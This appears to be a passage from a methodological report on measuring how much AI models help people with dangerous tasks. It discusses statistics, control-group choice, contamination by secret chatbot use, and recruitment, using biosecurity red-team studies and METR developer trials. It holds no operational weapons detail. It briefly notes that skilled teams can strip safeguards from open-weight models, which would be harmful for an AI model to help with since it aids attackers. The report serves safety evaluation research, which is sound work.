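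The 0.63-point gap between the two gains could also be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 1.4 times as large as for either gain alone, because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction, so the gap between them is even weaker evidence.

The students were also atypical, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than OpenAI had planned. The company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or how they compared with the experts, but it noted that on two of the five tasks, access to GPT-4 brought students up to the level of experts who had only the internet.

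Reporting the groups separately was clearly right. A single average would have shown a gain of about 0.57 points, which describes neither group.

The correction for multiple comparisons is more debatable. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks, which makes 25 possible tests in each group. If a model had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 72 percent chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 0.05 level. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces this risk by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 25 tests a P value has to be below 0.002.

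That protection makes gains harder to detect in a small trial. With 25 people using the model and 25 not, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations at the usual significance level. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) For the same chance at the stricter level, the gain has to be about 1.05 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

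Without the correction, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant, probably for the experts, whose gain was larger, though OpenAI doesn't specify the group. There is a decent case for taking that result seriously, because total accuracy is an obvious summary of the five tasks and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap, as accuracy and completeness surely do. But OpenAI listed five outcomes without naming a main one, and researchers who can choose the most important outcome after seeing the results can nearly always find something significant. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome beforehand, the uncorrected result would be hard to dispute.

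### RAND's 2024 study of teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested teams instead of individuals in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a red-team study for RAND in which researchers played the part of attackers. The study used two models from the summer of 2023.

Twelve teams of three, called "red cells", each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and the first model, and the third had the internet and the second model. The suggested mix for each team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of AI models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

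Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological or operational feasibility. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan needed high scores on both to do well overall.

Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30, and plans from teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.64), and no plan scored in the range the researchers called satisfactory.

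The study's published team scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of model access that runs from about 1.25 points worse to about 0.8 points better. This rules out a large improvement but not a moderate one. The study also had only four internet-only teams, so one unusual team could change the result. The lowest-scoring of the four was the only team in the study that spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

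The exercise had 15 teams, but the P value covers only the 12 red cells. The other three teams all had access to a model and worked on one of the scenarios. The two "crimson cells" had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. The "black cell" was highly experienced with AI models but had no background in biology or operations. Mouton and colleagues added the black cell after seeing other teams struggle to get useful help.

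| Team in this scenario | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Red | First model | 2.37 |
| Red | Second model | 3.24 |
| Crimson | First model | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Second model | 1.25 |
| Black | Second model | 5.24 |

Scores ranged over four points among the three teams using the second model, while access to a model changed the average red team's score by 0.22 points. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition appeared to affect scores more than access to AI did. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the black cell scored almost twice as high as the corresponding red teams.

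The black cell's score was the highest of all 15, but that ranking is uncertain. The team started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black cell behind one of the red teams, though still far ahead of the others in its scenario.

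The team's success also doesn't show that skill with AI makes a model more dangerous. Mouton and colleagues examined the team's conversations with the model and attributed the strong biology score to diligent reading of published research. The team's members would count as biology novices by most definitions, but they wrote one of the best biological plans in the study, so qualifications are a rough guide to what people can do when they have weeks to learn.

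The crimson and black cells also had no internet-only counterparts, so their scores show how well the teams did with a model, but not how much the model helped them. A crimson cell that scored 1.25 with a model might have scored 1 without it, or 2. To estimate uplift for each kind of team, the researchers would have needed several teams of that kind with a model and several without.

### Trained participants in 2026

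Anthropic has published several tests of trained people in 2026, all on written plans instead of laboratory work. In its April virology trial, 10 biologists used an older model, Opus 4.6, and 12 used the new model, Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures and the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3. So trained people benefited from a better model, although none of them produced a complete plan.

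In another test of the same model, ten biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defense had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a biological catastrophe. Graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Specialists in biological defense and related fields consistently produced largely feasible scenarios with the model. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies existing ability, but also wrote that experts can already find credible routes to such harm. It's hard to tell how much the model added without a group of specialists working unaided.

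In June, Anthropic reported an exercise that came closer to isolating the value of specialist knowledge. Six biologists with PhDs each teamed up with an expert in using AI models, and each team used Mythos 5 to design a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

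This result is interesting, but the evidence is weak. If the six teams had finished in random order, there would have been a one in five chance of at least two generalist teams beating every specialist team. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it.

The exercise did suggest a large saving in time. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours. Time saved can be a more informative outcome than success when the participants are experts, who may succeed at a task with or without AI. But the 72.5 days are the graders' guess, and OpenAI found no time savings when it measured them in 2024, though with a much weaker model and short tasks.

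When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams, although the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting technical details, such as a conflict between several disease-resistance genes that the model had not mentioned. Together, the two exercises suggest that generalists with a good model can come close to specialists on this kind of planning, but are too small to show which group does better.

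Experts also disagree about how useful a model is. In September, Anthropic reported that three chemistry experts had rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero. With a panel this small, replacing one expert can change the finding.

In a randomized trial, the number of participants needed to detect a given gain rises with the square of the spread in their scores. If that spread is twice as large for experts as for novices, a trial of experts needs four times as many people, and experts are much harder to recruit.

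### Which group gives the better warning

Some people who work on biosecurity argue that developers should pay more attention to experts. Capable users know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they will get dangerous help from a model before novices can. On this view, by the time a trial shows that untrained people can do the work, people with some training may have been benefiting for several generations of models. In the ten-step example, the weaker model already helps the partly trained person a great deal while doing little for the novice.

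Past attacks lend some support to this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The person behind the 2001 letter attacks in the United States was probably a senior biodefense researcher. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological program to a poor understanding of the bacterium it used. If they are right, the most worrying user may be a trained person with a specific gap in knowledge, who is neither a novice nor an expert in the relevant sense.

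The main reply is Gupta and colleagues' point about who becomes newly able to carry out an attack. A model that lets a chemistry undergraduate do a virologist's work would create a new attacker, whereas one that saves a virologist a month may not.

That reply is stronger because far more people lack a biology PhD than have one. If one person in a million would attempt a mass-casualty attack, a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs would have about 300 potential attackers without a PhD and 0.2 with one. Raising the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point for the 300 would add 0.3 expected successful attacks, which is more than the 0.2 added by taking the PhDs from certain failure to certain success.

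This calculation assumes that trained people are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, which the historical cases call into question. It also leaves out the possibilities that groups recruit people with the skills they need and that experts' attacks would be much deadlier. Still, it shows why a small improvement for novices could matter more than a large one for experts.

A lot depends on how far written help can replace practice. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on the need for tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill acquired through practice. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a typical novice usually fails, even with AI, but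 the Norwegian case shows that an unusually determined person can succeed, and the danger may come from such people.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gupta and colleagues are right that a threshold about novices calls for a test of novices. But a developer also needs time to prepare safeguards, and a test that turns positive only when novices have become dangerous leaves no time for that. Anthropic's framework accommodates both concerns with two thresholds. One covers people with basic technical backgrounds and known weapons, and the other covers expert-backed teams and new weapons.

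It is less clear that expert uplift comes first. Novices have already made large gains on written biology exams, so their uplift was not a late signal on that kind of task. The claim is more plausible for laboratory work, where novices have gained little, but testing it would take laboratory trials with trained people. OpenAI's study tested both groups on written tasks but gave them different versions of GPT-4, so it did not compare their uplift directly. Measuring the gap between novice and expert uplift as precisely as an ordinary trial measures uplift in one group would also take about four times as many participants, even if experts' scores vary no more than novices' scores.

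## What the control group is allowed to use

A control group always has some technology, and the measured uplift depends on which technology that is. One practitioner gave Paskov and colleagues the example of Copilot, an AI tool that writes computer code. Programmers already had editors that completed words and lines before Copilot came out, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to those editors. A comparison with programmers who had only a plain text editor would probably show more uplift.

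In the hypothetical task from earlier, 10 percent of novices succeed with the web alone, 30 percent with an older model and 40 percent with a new one. The table adds invented success rates for other control groups.

| What the control group may use | Question the trial answers | Control group's success rate | Gain with the new model | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does the model help someone who has no other source? | 1% | 39 points | 40 |
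| Textbooks or supplied papers | What does it add to a small library? | 4% | 36 points | 10 |
| The web as it was in 2022 | What has AI changed since then? | 8% | 32 points | 5 |
| Today's web without AI | What does it add to looking things up? | 10% | 30 points | 4 |
| Today's web with its built-in AI | What does it add to an ordinary search? | 20% | 20 points | 2 |
| The best openly available model | What does it add to what anyone can download? | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 |
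| The developer's previous model | How much better is it than its predecessor? | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Advice from a human expert | Can it replace a knowledgeable adviser? | 50% | −10 points | 0.8 |

The order of the rows can change, since an openly available model may be better than a developer's older one. The table uses the same 40 percent success rate for the new model's users in every row. In most trials these users also have the control group's tools, so their success rate would probably rise somewhat from row to row.

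### Control groups without AI

If the control group must work from memory, without any resources, a study can show that a model conveys useful information, but access to a library would also help participants. Anyone who treats the result as a measure of danger is attributing to the model help that people could get almost anywhere.

Supplying papers or textbooks gives researchers more control over what participants know, but it can bias the result in either direction. Replacing the web with a few textbooks can inflate the measured uplift, because the control group has fewer resources than people would have in real life. If researchers instead pick out exactly the right document, they do part of the task for everyone. In one long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave novices the published paper the task was based on, and acknowledged that this probably reduced the uplift they could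 measure.

Giving both groups the source material can greatly reduce the measured uplift. Suppose a task requires finding the right paper and then understanding it. With the web, 30 percent of people find it and 40 percent of those understand it, so 12 percent succeed. With a model, 90 percent find it and 60 percent of those understand it, so 54 percent succeed. If the researchers give both groups the paper, the success rates become 40 and 60 percent, and the uplift falls from 42 percentage points to 20.

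Most trials of dangerous tasks let the control group use today's web but not AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends this choice by arguing that a test of usefulness should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which the company took to be the internet. That argument was stronger when few people used chatbots. For someone who already has a free chatbot on their phone, that chatbot is the easiest alternative to a new AI model.

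Gupta and colleagues define uplift as the gain over other publicly available research or tools, and give internet search, open literature and community forums as examples. Their control group had a traditional search engine. But other companies' chatbots are also publicly available tools, so the definition, read literally, requires a stronger control group with access to them.

"The web" also includes many kinds of resources. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If the control group had been restricted to written sources, AI might well have looked more useful. The web can even contain the answers to a study's test questions. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found exam questions posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one exam early.

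A web-only trial gives a reasonable estimate of how much a model adds to searching and reading. If people already have other models that are nearly as good, that estimate overstates how much releasing the model would change.

Some researchers want the control group to have the web as it was before AI became common. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources". Researchers can't give participants the web of 2023, so in practice this means today's web with AI tools blocked. Participants can therefore still read everything published since then, including pages written with AI.

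Filtering searches by date would remove many of the newer pages, but the search engine would still rank the rest by today's methods. It is hard to tell which direction the remaining error goes, because new papers and videos make the control group perform better than its 2023 equivalent, while many poor AI-written pages could make it perform worse.

### Control groups with AI or expert help

The simplest control condition is to let people search as they normally do, including with any AI built into the search engine. The comparison then measures what the new model adds to ordinary search habits. But search companies often change their products, so two trials a few months apart may give their control groups different tools without the researchers knowing. Readers who take the result as the effect of AI in general will underestimate that effect, because the control group also had access to some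 AI.

*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) shows how quickly the distinction between chatbots and search engines can blur. Its researchers asked 20 students to learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The versions available then kept chatbot and search separate, but by the time they wrote up the study, Google could show AI-generated results and ChatGPT could retrieve web pages, so repeating the study would mean comparing two mixtures of search and AI.

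An older model is a good control for measuring the value of an upgrade, as in METR's pilot with two versions of Claude. Both groups should have the same interface and safeguards, or the comparison will also measure those differences. The older model also has to stay the same during the trial, which researchers can't always ensure. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests while the team was still planning its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

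A small gain over an older model doesn't show how dangerous the new one is, because both could be harmless or both could be very dangerous.

The best openly available model is a more useful comparison for release decisions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers can keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a new open model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They also complain that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

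Researchers should give the control group a model without safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A control group whose model refuses requests would therefore be worse off than a real attacker, and the new model would look more dangerous than it is.

This comparison also goes out of date quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, citing sources from 2024 and 2025. If that still holds, much of a new proprietary model's advantage over the best open-weight model could disappear within a year.

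Whether to allow closed models is harder to decide. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) suggests also comparing an open release with a closed model accessed through its developer's service. The result then depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they reliably block dangerous requests, attackers can't get dangerous help from the model, and giving the control group a version without safeguards would make the new model look too safe.

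Paskov and colleagues report that some studies set a strong baseline by giving the control group access to human experts. This tests whether a model can substitute for a knowledgeable adviser. Researchers have to decide how many hours of advice participants get and whether they all talk to the same expert, since one good teacher could change the result.

A model may be unsafe even if people using it do worse than people advised by an expert. Most novices have no expert to ask, and an expert can advise only a few people at a time. A model that gives somewhat worse advice but is available to millions could therefore do far more harm.

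### Contamination

Contamination means that people in the control group use AI when they shouldn't, with or without realizing it. It pulls the control group's success rate toward that of the people with the model. If a share *c* of the control group uses AI and benefits from it fully, then:

observed risk difference = (1 − *c*) × true risk difference

Suppose the true success rates are 10 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 16 percent. The risk difference falls from 30 percentage points to 24, and the risk ratio falls from 4 to 2.5.

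When success is rare, even a little contamination of the control group can greatly distort the ratio of success rates. If the true rates are 1 percent without AI and 20 percent with it, the ratio is 20. If one in twenty people in the control group uses AI, the group's success rate nearly doubles and the ratio drops to about 10, although the risk difference falls by only about one percentage point. In a safety test, this error is worse than one in the opposite direction because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

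AI summaries in search results are the easiest kind of contamination to overlook, since people may read them without choosing to use AI. Researchers can usually turn them off or block them. AI-written web pages are harder to block because nobody has a complete list of them, but they probably matter less, since participants can't ask a page follow-up questions or show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

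Private use of chatbots is the most serious problem because it gives the control group much of what the treatment group has. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that drug trials differ because people who don't receive a new drug can rarely get it elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants may turn to chatbots after hours. Longer studies give them more chances to do so. An afternoon trial in a supervised room avoids most of this risk but provides less evidence about what someone could learn in two months.

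AI help can also reach the control group through other participants. If classmates or colleagues are in different groups, someone with access to the model may pass on its answers.

### How well the countermeasures work

Hong and colleagues did more than most researchers to keep the control group from using AI. They supplied laptops and phones for the sessions, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and put the two groups in separate rooms. Firewalls can block only the tools that researchers know about, and they don't cover a participant's own phone at home. The researchers forbade the internet group to use AI and told everyone not to study the tasks outside the sessions, but they had to rely on participants' honesty for both.

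In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions. People may underreport breaking the rules, so the true number could be higher.

Even so, secret AI use in the internet group cannot have hidden a large increase in the number of people completing the core sequence. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed it, so even if nobody in an internet group with no access to AI had done so, the gap would have been just 5.2 points, chance aside. The risk ratio is less reliable, because a few successes due to secret AI use could have changed it greatly.

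Zhang and colleagues used lighter safeguards. They told the control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and they logged every request to the models on their platform. The logs would show whether a control participant had used the study's own models, but not whether they had opened a chatbot in another window, which the researchers concede they couldn't rule out. Their main reassurance was that most people doing the written tasks were staff working in person for hourly pay, who got no bonus for good answers and therefore had little reason to cheat.

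Attackers are presumably motivated. Bonuses are an obvious way to motivate participants too, but they also reward people for breaking the rules.

Practitioners also suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers offer an amnesty after the study. Participants can then admit to using AI without losing any pay, and the researchers can exclude their data. This should produce more honest answers than a survey in which people fear that admitting AI use could cost them money. Paskov and colleagues report no figures on how well this or the other proposed measures work.

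Excluding control participants who admit to using AI has the same drawback as excluding dropouts, because the people removed may be the most determined members of the group, or the ones who were stuck. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without the AI users as a check.

Researchers can also correct for contamination if they know how common it was. They divide the observed risk difference by the difference between the groups' rates of AI use. In the earlier example, everyone in the treatment group and a fifth of the control group used AI, a difference of 80 percentage points. Dividing the observed 24-point risk difference by 0.8 gives the true difference of 30 points. This method assumes that group assignment affects results only through AI use, and that the researchers have an accurate figure for secret use, which they usually lack.

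Researchers could include a few questions on which popular chatbots make a distinctive mistake. Counting how often the same mistake appears in the control group's answers would give a better estimate of chatbot use than relying on participants to admit it.

### Fixed and moving reference points

Even when control participants use only what they are allowed, researchers must still decide whether to compare a new model with a fixed alternative, such as the web before AI, or with whatever is available when the model comes out. The gain over current alternatives is usually called marginal uplift, and the sum of the gains since a fixed date is cumulative uplift. The two can differ greatly over several models.

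Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the web alone, and each of five successive models raises the success rate by a factor of 1.3.

| Model | Success rate | Ratio to the previous model | Ratio to the web alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 16.9% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 22.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 28.6% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 37.1% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

If a developer treats a doubling of the success rate as dangerous and compares each model with the previous one, all five models pass. If it compares them with the web, the third is the first to fail. The constant ratio also hides the growth in the steps, from 3 percentage points for the first model to 8.6 for the fifth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, which would make this growth visible.

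The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem: each release adds only a little risk, and nobody notices when the total becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. Risk in the table grows this way until the success rate approaches 100 percent. Tse and colleagues favor comparing new models with existing ones, but they accept that small increases can compound and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

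A moving reference point also gives companies an excuse. Suppose two developers are about to release equally capable models, each of which would raise the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. Each developer can say that its model adds nothing because the other will be available anyway. Both claims are true given the other release, but together the two companies have added 30 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a version of this where every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. The paper also leaves open whether a company may count its own earlier models in the baseline, which would make each risky release look safer than the one before.

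A developer that compares all its models with the same fixed baseline can keep track of the total risk they add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets its baseline at the risk without any use of language models, estimated mainly from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgment.

The objection is that the total gain over the web may be the wrong number for deciding whether to withhold a model. In the table, people's success rate is 27.1 points higher with the fifth model than with the web. But if the fourth model is already free to download, withholding the fifth would reduce attackers' success rate by only 8.6 points. A rule based on the web would hold the fifth model's developer responsible for all 27.1 points, even though it can't control most of them. It would also deny everyone else the benefits of the new model for a fairly small gain in safety.

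The conditions of a fixed baseline date also become harder to recreate over time. As people get used to asking chatbots, they may lose practice at finding and combining sources themselves. A control group recruited in 2030 and told to use only the web could then do worse than one recruited in 2023. The measured uplift would rise even if the model had not improved, because part of it would reflect a lost skill. Researchers could instead compare new participants with an old control group's recorded results, but the two groups would have been tested at different times and without random assignment between them.

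Both comparisons are worth having. The cumulative figure better indicates how much protection society needs, for instance in screening orders for dangerous materials. Marginal uplift is more relevant to whether a particular release will make things worse. When measuring marginal uplift, it makes sense to count only alternatives that nobody can take back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open-weight one. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer should restrict it, and nobody should use its availability to justify releasing another.

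Developers who change the reference point over time could also track how far it has moved by comparing each new version with the last. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents that modify themselves. The developer tests each update against a fixed earlier version, so that the agent can't gradually get worse unnoticed. Before replacing that fixed version, the developer has to run a "bridge test" that compares it directly with its replacement and allows only a stated loss. The total loss then can't exceed the sum of the stated losses.

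In uplift research, the equivalent would be to include the previous reference model in any trial that introduces a new one. Multiplying the ratios from successive trials would then estimate the cumulative uplift. Suppose five independent trials each find a ratio of 1.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.0 to 1.7. No single trial shows convincingly that its model is better than the one before, but together they imply a cumulative ratio of 3.7, with an interval from about 2.1 to 6.7, which is good evidence of at least a doubling. This works only if the tasks and the kind of participants stay the same and success rates stay well below 100 percent.

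### Trials with two comparison groups

The most direct way to measure both marginal and cumulative uplift is to run two control groups on the same task. Anthropic came close to this in its April 2026 virology trial, where one comparison group had an older model and another had only the internet. The biologists with the new model did better than both groups, but each group had at most twelve people, so the size of either gain is very uncertain.

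Other trials also tested more than one model but made little use of the comparison between models. RAND's 2024 study had internet-only teams and teams with one of two models, and Anthropic's 2025 trials tested more than one Claude model against people with only the internet. Researchers who test several models at once can compare them with each other with little extra effort.

A trial comparing the web with and without its built-in AI would be just as useful. It would show how much AI search summaries help people on a given task, and therefore how much they distort a study's results when researchers fail to block them.

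The main obstacle to a second control group is that gains over a strong alternative are harder to detect. If 10 percent of participants succeed with the web, 30 percent with the older model and 40 percent with the new one, researchers would need about 40 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting the new model's advantage over the web with an ordinary two-sided test. They would need about 475 per group for the same chance of detecting its advantage over the older model.

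## How participants are recruited, paid and trained

Researchers who need hundreds of people for a trial usually recruit whoever is available. Who signs up, what the researchers pay them for and how well they use AI all affect the result. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups similar to each other, but not to the people the study is about.

### Effects on one group or both

Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at a task without a model and 40 percent succeed with it. The table uses invented numbers to show how a bonus for success or a course in using AI might change those rates.

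| What changes | Without the model | With the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| A bonus adds 10 points to both success rates | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| A bonus doubles both success rates | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4 |
| A bonus leads a third of the control group to use the model secretly | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |
| A course in using AI helps only the people who have the model | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5 |

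Even a bonus that affects both groups equally changes either the difference between their success rates or the ratio. Adding the same number of points to both rates lowers the ratio, while multiplying both by the same factor increases the difference. Secret AI use and AI training each affect only one group, so they change both measures.

### Recruitment and proxy participants

Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them. Most of these studies found participants through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach, and half had 110 participants or fewer.

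Each recruitment channel supplies different people. University advertisements attract students, who are used to learning from written material and probably to using chatbots. Online platforms can supply a thousand people for a short written task, but not for weeks of supervised laboratory work. An AI developer's own staff are easy to find and can handle sensitive material, but they are presumably better than most people at using models, and they may care how the study turns out. Professionals are often too expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had recruited law students instead of lawyers for this reason.

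Attackers can't be recruited at all, so researchers use proxy participants, such as students or biologists, who stand in for them. Proxies can match attackers' education fairly well, but they are unlikely to match their persistence. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 5 percent chance of success without a model and a 15 percent chance with it:

| Attempts before giving up | Without the model | With the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
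|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 |
| 5 | 23% | 56% | 33 points | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 32 points | 1.5 |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 8 points | 1.1 |

A trial of people who give up after one attempt would miss most of the gain for an attacker who makes five or 20 attempts. For someone who makes 50, the model hardly affects the chance of eventual success, though it saves a lot of time. Real people learn from their failures, so their results wouldn't follow these numbers exactly.

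### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recruited all ten participants from a single employer, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. None had experience of laboratory biology. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, and anyone who failed could try once more.

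| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Made the protein, according to a laboratory test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the pilot, say the results are consistent with uplift. But if ChatGPT had made no difference, there would still have been about a 26 percent chance of a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favor. With five people per group, only a gap of four or five people would be statistically significant.

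Groups this small can also differ from the start. If four of the ten people were unusually good at practical work, there was about an even chance that at least three of them would be in the same group.

The second attempts are harder to interpret because an expert advised people who had got stuck. Four people in the internet group needed a second attempt, compared with two in the ChatGPT group, so this help probably narrowed the gap. The study also recruited employees of a national laboratory, who are likely to be more comfortable with technical instructions than most people. This could be one reason why three of the five managed without AI.

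A small study can reveal how things go wrong. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. They found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Researchers can discover a problem like this by watching one or two people, but they would need many more to find out how common it is.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical significance, because people's aptitude and motivation vary so much. But that variation is also a reason to recruit more people. Even a detailed description of how someone used ChatGPT can't show whether they would have done as well without it.

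They also suggest a rule of thumb that ties the size of a study to the attacker's persistence. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have at least 100 people. The rule makes some sense, because such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average before quitting if every attempt failed. But even with 100 participants, each with a 1 percent chance of success, there would be a 37 percent chance that none succeeded.

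### METR's trial of software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of open-source developers. The researchers advertised through professional networks and online forums and contacted contributors to popular projects. From the 51 people who expressed interest, they chose about 20 with long experience of their projects. The final data came from 16 developers, whom the researchers paid $150 an hour.

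The developers completed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed that AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

The choice of participants probably explains much of this result. The participants had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Newcomers to the same projects might well have worked faster with AI.

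Becker and colleagues also worried that heavy AI users might have declined to take part, because participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI. Nobody gave this as a reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that this restriction would put them off joining another such study.

### Why METR changed its design

METR began a second trial in August 2025, and this time developers' reluctance to work without AI became the main problem. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original 16, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Pay fell to $50 an hour. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown.

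METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers had refused to take part. Among those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 percent. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the measured saving is only 7 percent.

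The developer chooses the tasks before the researchers assign them, so the comparison is still fair for those seven tasks, but it doesn't apply to the three the developer held back. Tasks that people abandon after assignment are a more serious problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If developers tended to abandon the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

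METR thinks both kinds of selection made AI look less helpful than it was, so the true time saving is probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates an overall speedup of 6 percent, or 20 percent after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large speedup and does not offer the 20 percent as a best guess.

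METR concluded from interviews and surveys that developers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI, although the pay cut probably contributed. The trial can't separate the two causes, because pay fell while AI tools were improving. METR could have measured the effect of pay directly by randomly offering developers either $50 or $150 and comparing how many accepted.

METR is considering several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to go without AI. Setting everyone the same task would prevent them from choosing what to submit, but would make the work less realistic. METR could also have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit, but it could put off even more people, since they would risk losing AI for the whole study. METR's later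 pilot with Claude Fable 5 avoided these problems by setting one task and giving everyone an AI model.

As more people come to rely on AI, trials of dangerous tasks will probably face the same difficulty. The people most willing to spend weeks without AI may be those who benefit from it least.

### Paying for time, completion or success

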